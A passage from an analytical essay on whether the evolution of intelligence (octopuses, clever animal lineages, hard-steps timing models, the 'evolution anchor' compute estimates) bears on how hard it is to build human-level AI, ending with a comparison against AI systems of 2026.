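Octopuses may also be less of an exception than their ancient split from vertebrates suggests. *Nautilus*, a distant relative that probably resembles early cephalopods, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The vampire squid, a closer relative, has a small, smooth brain. Several coastal octopus species have folded brains, and the folds probably evolved more than once within the group.

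The eight origins are less independent than the count suggests, because three of them are in apes and monkeys. All eight are also evidence about the preconditions for a technological species, not about the step from those preconditions to such a species. For that step, the argument has to rely on how quickly it happened and on signs that the earliest human technology began with common behaviour. For instance, monkeys pounding stones produce flakes almost indistinguishable from some of the earliest supposed cutting tools.

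The last step was probably not very easy, because clever animals in other lineages have not taken it. Dolphins have had large brains for at least 15 million years, and parrots have probably been clever for 30 million. If each such lineage reached human level at an average rate of once per 10 million years, the chance that neither would have done so by now is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1%. The first observers on a planet cannot find predecessors, but at that rate they would usually have arrived sooner.

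The reason clever animals appeared so late also affects how many we should expect in future. One proposed trigger is global cooling, which makes it easier to keep a large brain from overheating. But parrots probably became clever before the main cooling, and primates and elephants evolved large brains in warm places. A simpler explanation is that relative brain size changes at random over time in each lineage. Because it cannot fall below zero, the largest brains tend to get larger, and they do so faster if the number of species is also growing. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the number of species has kept growing. If it has, clever lineages should become more common, and most opportunities for a species like ours to evolve are still to come.

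### From a dolphin's ancestor to humans

Human-level intelligence evolved with most of the available time still left, and a calculation from an online forum estimates how strongly this favours an easy last step. Humans and dolphins last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago, and complex life may have another billion years left. On these figures, human-level intelligence took 100 million of the 1,100 million years available.

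On the easy hypothesis, steady progress from that ancestor reliably leads to human-level intelligence after some unknown time. On the hard hypothesis, a lucky event with a tiny constant chance per year must also occur after the steady progress. The calculation treats every length of steady progress up to 100 million years as equally likely and rules out longer ones because humans already exist.

If the last step is easy, the chance that human-level intelligence arrives in the hundredth million-year interval is 1 in 100. If it is hard, the lucky event on successful planets is equally likely at any time between the end of the steady progress and the end of the window, so the chance is about 1 in 1,050. The dates therefore favour an easy last step by about 10 to 1.

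The shared ancestor, which lived 100 million years ago, was not as clever as a dolphin. If the question is how hard it is to get from dolphin level to human level, the count should perhaps start when primates became about as clever as dolphins. Counting from 20 million years ago raises the ratio to about 50 to 1. But the period in which large animals can exist might end early. If there is a 20% chance that it ends 200 million years after the shared ancestor, the original ratio falls to about 4.5 to 1.

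These figures assume that the steady progress took less than 100 million years on both hypotheses, which leaves out some evidence for the hard one. On the hard hypothesis, a planet where the steady progress finishes early is more likely to produce observers, because it has more time left for the lucky event. About 17% of observers would find that the steady progress took less than 100 million years on the hard hypothesis, compared with 9% on the easy one.

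To include it, let $T$ be the available time and $t$ the time humans took, and allow the steady progress to last for any part of $T$. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{T}{2t} = \frac{1100}{200} = 5.5$$

This is the formula that gave the minimum odds for a fast origin of life, with humans' arrival in place of life's.

| Assumption | Ratio for "easy" in the original calculation | Ratio after weighting by the chance of success |
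|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,100 million years used | About 10 | 5.5 |
| 20 of 1,020 million years used | About 50 | About 25 |
| 100 million years used, and one planet in five has an early deadline | About 4.5 | About 5.3 |
| 100 million years used, with a 20% chance that every planet has an early deadline | About 4.5 | About 1.5 |

The last two rows differ because planets with short windows rarely produce observers if the last step is hard. If only some planets have short windows, most observers live on the others, and the early deadline hardly matters. If every planet has a short window, humans did not arrive early. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to favour the first possibility. They accept that some natural event could make Earth uninhabitable for large mammals long before the Sun does, but point out that many Earth-like planets should have longer windows, since stars slightly lighter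 than the Sun last longer and are more common.

A ratio of 5.5 would raise someone's confidence that the last step is easy from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to only 38%. This evidence is useful, but far weaker than the evidence octopuses provide about learning and tool use.

### Clever lineages that get stuck

A sceptic can reply that many species become clever and then stop advancing. Some may be too solitary for complex communication to help them much, and others may lack hands. A species might become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would bring little benefit. We necessarily descend from a lineage with the right features, so our rapid progress may be a poor guide to what usually happens.

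Supporters of the timing argument respond by counting clever lineages instead of years. Suppose that 30 lineages will become clever during Earth's history and that the human one was the third. If each has a one in two chance of reaching human level, the chance that the third is the first to succeed is 1 in 8. If success is so rare that all 30 would almost certainly fail, then if one does succeed, it is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance that it is the third is 1 in 30. The human lineage's early place therefore favours the hypothesis of even odds over that of rare success by nearly 4 to 1.

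The answer does not depend much on what counts as clever. A list that included seals, tigers and some dogs might have 30 lineages so far and 300 over Earth's whole history, so humans would still come from the first tenth. If each lineage had a 1 in 20 chance, the probability that the thirtieth would be the first to succeed would be about 1.1%, compared with 0.33% if success were extremely rare, which is still a ratio of about 3.4 to 1.

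But the conclusion depends on the list. If each clever lineage has a 1 in 20 chance of success, a planet with 300 of them will very likely have at least one that succeeds, even though 19 out of 20 get stuck. The timing argument can therefore hold for the planet even if the sceptic is right about almost every clever species on it.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* raises a different objection to the timing argument, that a hard bottleneck "need not be crossed late". A lineage may have to develop language before it settles into another stable way of communicating, after which its chance is largely gone. Lineages that succeed would then do so quickly, however rare they are. This is a good answer to the version of the calculation that starts 20 million years ago, because that version measures time within our own lineage. It is a weaker answer if we count lineages instead, since each new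 lineage gets its own chance. If each chance were tiny, the first success would usually come much later in the sequence of lineages.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many clever lineages have yet to appear. If they keep appearing at a constant rate and success is extremely rare, 10% of successful planets will have their first success in the first tenth of the available time. If the rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed, only 1% will. If the recent burst of clever animals is nearly over, humans were not early and the argument is much weaker.

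### Whether one transition predicts the next

The evidence for clever animals would support an easy last step more directly if success at one level made success at the next more likely. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) offers a way to think about this by sorting nervous systems into five types according to their control flow, the routes that information takes between the senses and the muscles.

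| Type | Examples | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Local connections link sensing to movement |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | A brain combines the senses and sends commands, mostly in one direction |
| Recurrent | Insects | Outputs feed back into earlier stages, which supports working memory |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several recurrent systems process the same information in parallel |
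| Reflective | Humans | The brain can represent and change its own control flow |

In their account, these changes evolve for ordinary reasons. For example, a recurrent brain can pass information through the same cells repeatedly, while a one-way brain would need extra layers that use more energy. The change may not give the animal any new abilities at first, but its descendants can evolve abilities that could not have evolved with the old design.

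Two animals can therefore behave alike but have very different prospects for evolving greater intelligence. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's doubt about whether clever brains can be extended, and it suggests comparing how brains work as well as what animals can do. Octopus brains compare well, since Barron and colleagues place them in the same class as those of crows and apes. If the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had only a simple nervous system, the two groups evolved laminated brains separately. Insects also seem to have evolved recurrent brains independently.

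Barron and colleagues do not see the sequence as a ladder that lineages tend to climb. A nematode, for instance, can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. They call their explanations speculative because brains do not fossilise, and they do not estimate how likely any transition was.

How well the earlier transitions predict the last one depends on how similar they are to it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% of such transitions are easy or that only half are. The last one then has a 70% chance of being easy, and learning that two others were easy would raise this to about 81%. If the last transition is a different kind of event, the chance should stay at 70%.

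The transition to reflection may differ from the first four. Those reorganised the brains of individual animals, and natural selection could have favoured each of them in one animal at a time. Barron and colleagues leave open whether reflection requires language or language requires reflection. If reflection needed language, it also needed other individuals who shared that language, and the evolution of insect and octopus brains is a poor guide to how often shared language evolves.

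## What early waypoints say about the difficulty of building AI

Even if octopus-level cognition is easy to evolve from a simple worm, we need a premise connecting evolution with engineering to conclude anything about AI. In Shulman and Bostrom's reconstruction, this is the third premise: if evolution can produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then engineers can build it without extreme difficulty.

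### From evolution to engineering

Some of the evidence from animals does not depend on this premise. A honeybee can learn a rule about sameness with fewer than a million neurons, so a small physical system can do it. The selection effect can't weaken that conclusion, because the bee's brain has the same abilities however much luck its evolution took. But an engineer also has to find a design that works, and how easily evolution found one is relevant only if the two searches are comparable.

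Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of building intelligence. Natural selection has huge populations and many generations, but it explores only random changes close to what already exists. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory, plan ahead and choose what to try. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. If foresight usually speeds up the search, building intelligence should be much easier than the evolutionary bound.

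Those examples are all things people managed to do, so they can't show how often engineers beat evolution. Shulman allows that the speedup may vary from problem to problem, and it might be small for intelligence. For example, working designs might have so little in common that no theory helps anyone find them.

Saying that intelligence is not hard for evolution means that a living planet usually produces it over an enormous number of trials. An engineer whose search was no better than evolution's would need as many trials. The premise therefore requires that engineers either use far fewer resources per trial or need far fewer trials.

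### Which prerequisites engineers can skip

The search for AI is certainly shorter than evolution's in some respects. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, and molecular evolution may have taken up much of the selection that took place on Earth. Shulman makes the same point about multicellularity. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one of the hard steps, as Watson suggests, its improbability doesn't make computers harder to build.

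Neural prerequisites are harder to dismiss. Models of individual neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that these models could still be wrong in a subtle but important way. Evolution might also have been lucky to find the rules by which connections between neurons change with experience, or an early brain layout that happened to work at larger sizes. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum's idea that evolution did some of the useful work before neurons appeared, by organising the genome. A well-organised genome makes random changes more likely to be useful, so an engineer who simulated evolution with a cruder genome might get much worse results.

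On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman included the first brains among the rare events that engineers can skip. They can skip that step only if they have a substitute for a brain, and we can't learn from animals whether they do.

Every civilisation has brains that it can dissect, however unlikely those brains were to evolve. The selection effect that makes our own nervous system poor evidence about evolution therefore also guarantees that engineers have a working nervous system to study.

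### What copying evolution would cost

Someone who can neither design an intelligence nor copy a brain could still try to rerun evolution on a computer. If a fraction $f$ of planets produces human-level intelligence, the average number of runs needed for one success is $1/f$, so

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{f} \times \text{cost of one planet's run}$$

Estimates of the second factor already differ a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom's range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, sustained for a year (about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds), gives a total of $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations. The lower end looks like a mistake, because their least demanding neuron model needs about one operation per second, which gives $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations for $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years.

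The forecaster Ajeya Cotra reached nearly the same number by a different method. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes her calculation. Cotra assumed that nervous systems have existed for $10^{16}$ seconds, that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, and that the average animal had a brain like a nematode's, performing $10^4$ operations per second. Multiplying these gives $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra called this the evolution anchor and used it as a soft upper limit on the computation needed to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. She gave it 10% of the weight in a forecast that combined six such anchors.

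| Estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, all neurons for a billion years | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limit from the energy reaching Earth | $2 \times 10^{40}$ |
| The same approach with more generous assumptions, by Ege Erdil | $10^{45}$ |
| A blogger's simulation of living things atom by atom | $10^{60}$ |

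The last row shows how much the required computation depends on the level of detail in the animals' simulated surroundings. Simulating a world as simple as the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only about $10^{28}$ operations, which is negligible compared with $10^{41}$. Simulating the surroundings atom by atom would make the project infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward intelligence would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature, but nobody has shown how simple such a world could be.

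None of these figures includes the factor $1/f$. To see what waypoints contribute to it, take the four factors from the discussion of selected prerequisites and add a fifth, $P(H \mid C)$, for the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence:

$$f = P(E) \times P(N \mid E) \times P(A \mid N) \times P(C \mid A) \times P(H \mid C)$$

The first two factors, for a suitable planet and for the evolution of neurons, do not increase the compute estimate. Cotra's figure covers only the activity of neurons, so a simulated planet that never evolves neurons adds nothing to it. In any case, an engineer would start with neurons in place.

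Suppose that one nervous system in a thousand can be extended, that half of those lead to clever animals, and that one in fifty planets with clever animals goes on to produce human-level intelligence. These three remaining factors multiply to 1 in 100,000, which raises the computation required from $10^{41}$ to $10^{46}$. Now suppose that nobody had seen an octopus or a crow, and that a pessimist put the middle factor at one in a million instead of a half. The computation required would be $5 \times 10^{51}$. Seeing these animals lowers the pessimist's estimate by a factor of 500,000, but it doesn't change the one-in-a-thousand and one-in-fifty factors.

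Evidence from waypoints limits $1/f$ only for the stretch of evolution from the worm-like ancestor to the most intelligent side branch. Evidence from insects alone would limit it over an even shorter stretch.

### One long run or many short ones

Multiplying by $1/f$ may overstate the effort needed, because it assumes separate runs, where a run that completes nine hard steps and fails at the tenth contributes nothing to the next. In a single long run, each completed step stays completed, so the waiting times add up instead of the odds multiplying.

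Ege Erdil developed this idea in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, after the AI researcher John Schulman (no relation of the argument's Carl Shulman) remarked that many parallel computations are worth much less than one long one. On the hard-steps model, the chance of completing $n$ steps in time $T$ grows as $T^n$. If the chance on one planet is $p$, a run has to be longer by a factor of roughly

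$$p^{-1/n}$$

to have a fair chance of success. For $p$, Erdil used Hanson's theory of grabby aliens, which suggests that a civilisation able to spread between the stars arises about once per $10^{20}$ planets.

| Number of hard steps | How much longer the run must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ times |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ times |
| 3 | About 5 million times |
| 6 | About 2,000 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

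Erdil assumed about ten steps and concluded that selection might add only a factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt report a later, more cautious version, in which the correction is at most six orders of magnitude and the evolution anchor becomes $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$. Six orders is a little less than the formula gives for three hard steps. With Watson's revised count of two or three, the correction would be about seven to ten orders.

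The formula is also a best case, because it works only if the steps are about equally hard. A long run has to last long enough for its slowest step to happen. If one step accounts for nearly all of the improbability and the others are barely hard, the correction goes back towards $10^{20}$, however many steps there are. We can't tell from the dates which of these is true, for the same reason that we can't tell from the opening times of Hanson's locks which lock was hardest.

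The value of $p$ is just as uncertain. Erdil admitted that $p$ could be arbitrarily small in an infinite universe. If the odds were 1 in $10^{1000}$, as in Hard Intelligence, even ten equal steps would require a run $10^{100}$ times as long.

Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, then the part that matters was probably not hard. The argument does not rule out the single late step discussed in the previous section, which would fall at the very end. It also assumes that the engineer can start with something like an ape.

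### Mouse-level and chimp-level AI as a warning

If AI had to pass through the same levels as animals did, the waypoints would at least serve as milestones. Shulman warns in his slides that they might be poor ones, and that there may be "little warning from chimp- or mouse-level AI" before human-level AI.

The slides don't include the reasoning, but the warning follows a discussion of how few hard steps there can have been shortly before humans evolved. If the hard part came early, a machine as clever as a mouse would already be past it, and a few more improvements might be enough to reach human intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first fish to the first apes, and only a few million from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees to humans.

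A late hard step would also leave little warning, but for a different reason. Machines might stay at ape level for decades before the breakthrough. In the hard-steps model, a step has the same small chance of happening in every period and nothing leads up to it, so an observer who had watched ape-level machines for thirty years could predict how much longer it would take no better than on the first day. Engineers do not search at random, so their progress might be easier to predict, but not from the animal level their machines had reached.

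AI did not develop animal abilities in the order they evolved. The most capable systems learned to write, program and prove theorems before anyone had built an AI with the general abilities of a mouse. Sutton, quoted by Patel, said that matching a squirrel would be most of the way to human-level AI, but developers mostly did not take that route.

Other measurements have given more warning of AI progress than comparisons with chimpanzees. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss has fallen over time for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. The warning is incomplete because the curve leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model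 practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

### What working systems replace

The evolutionary argument was a substitute for direct evidence. In 2012 nobody had a machine with anything like general intelligence, so people who wanted to know whether one was feasible looked at evolution, the only process that had produced general intelligence. By December 2026 they could study such machines directly.

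Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even if they used a hundred times $10^{26}$ operations, they would be 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The typical model is more than 15 orders of magnitude below it.

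In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean and reports that the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. The work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt.

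This record bears on an old dispute about whether to keep using the anchor. In the discussion that Erdil started, one contributor wanted to discard it because it could never have predicted the success of deep learning, and proposed to forecast AI from the computation needed to train networks comparable to parts of the brain. Erdil replied that $10^{41}$ was meant as an upper limit, and that the progress of the previous decade did not rule out a requirement of about $10^{40}$. The record has now ruled out that requirement for mathematics, programming and much else. This doesn't refute the upper limit, but a limit so far above the true figure is of little use.

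Waypoints lose most of their influence on AI forecasts for the same reason. Suppose someone in 2012 gave engineers an 80% chance of building human-level AI within a century if intelligence is easy to evolve, and a 30% chance if it is hard. Evidence from octopuses that raised their confidence in easy evolution from 50% to 70% would have raised their forecast from 55% to 65%. Someone who has seen the systems of 2026 might put the two chances at 95% and 93%. The same evidence would move their forecast by less than half a percentage point.

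Current AI systems also partly resolve the worry about neurons. Artificial networks can prove theorems using arithmetic units far simpler than living nerve cells, so proving theorems doesn't require whatever undiscovered complexity those cells may have. But engineers took the general idea of a network from brains, and might have needed much longer to think of it without that example.

### Learning from what people wrote

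In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, nearly all of which people wrote or had some part in producing, so it starts with the results of a search that evolution and human culture had already carried out. Claude is therefore not a case of repeating evolution with few resources. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

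A rough calculation shows how large that inheritance might be. About $10^{11}$ people have ever lived, for perhaps $10^9$ seconds each on average. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, the figure Cotra used for a human brain, they performed about $10^{35}$ operations together. This is a billion times what it took to train a typical Claude model. Only a tiny part of that thinking left a written trace, so $10^{35}$ is an upper limit on what the models could have inherited from culture. This figure leaves out the evolution of the brains that did the thinking.

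The gap of 15 orders of magnitude therefore doesn't measure how much engineers outperform evolution at searching. It also doesn't show how much an engineer would save by cutting out evolution's waste, because nobody has run the simulated evolution that Shulman and Bostrom had in mind.

It is also weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Even if Hard Intelligence is true, any civilisation that builds computers has a written record that machines can learn from. The factor $1/f$, which would make rerunning evolution impractical, does not apply to a machine that starts from that record.

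The record of AI development might count against Hard Intelligence, which supposes that workable algorithms are rare. Engineers found one within decades, and the loss of their models fell fairly steadily as they improved them. This suggests that a smooth path exists for a system that can learn from a large body of existing text. Natural selection had no such text, so this is only weak evidence about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

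Through reinforcement learning, a model that practises on problems with checkable answers can find solutions that nobody wrote down. But the practice starts from a model already trained on human writing, and it remains unclear how far a machine could get by practice alone. A machine that reached human level in a simulated world, without any human data, would be much closer to a test of the evolutionary argument.

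Waypoints remain most useful for abilities that people have hardly written about. No text explains how a fish holds its position in a current or how a bee lands on a moving flower in enough detail for a reader to do it. Developers can collect other data on such skills from cameras or from people operating robots, but where data are scarce, the machine has to learn by trial and error, as animals and their ancestors did. In those cases, it is still useful to know that insects acquired much of their skill on a branch of evolution that did not lead to humans, with small brains and apparently without extraordinary luck.
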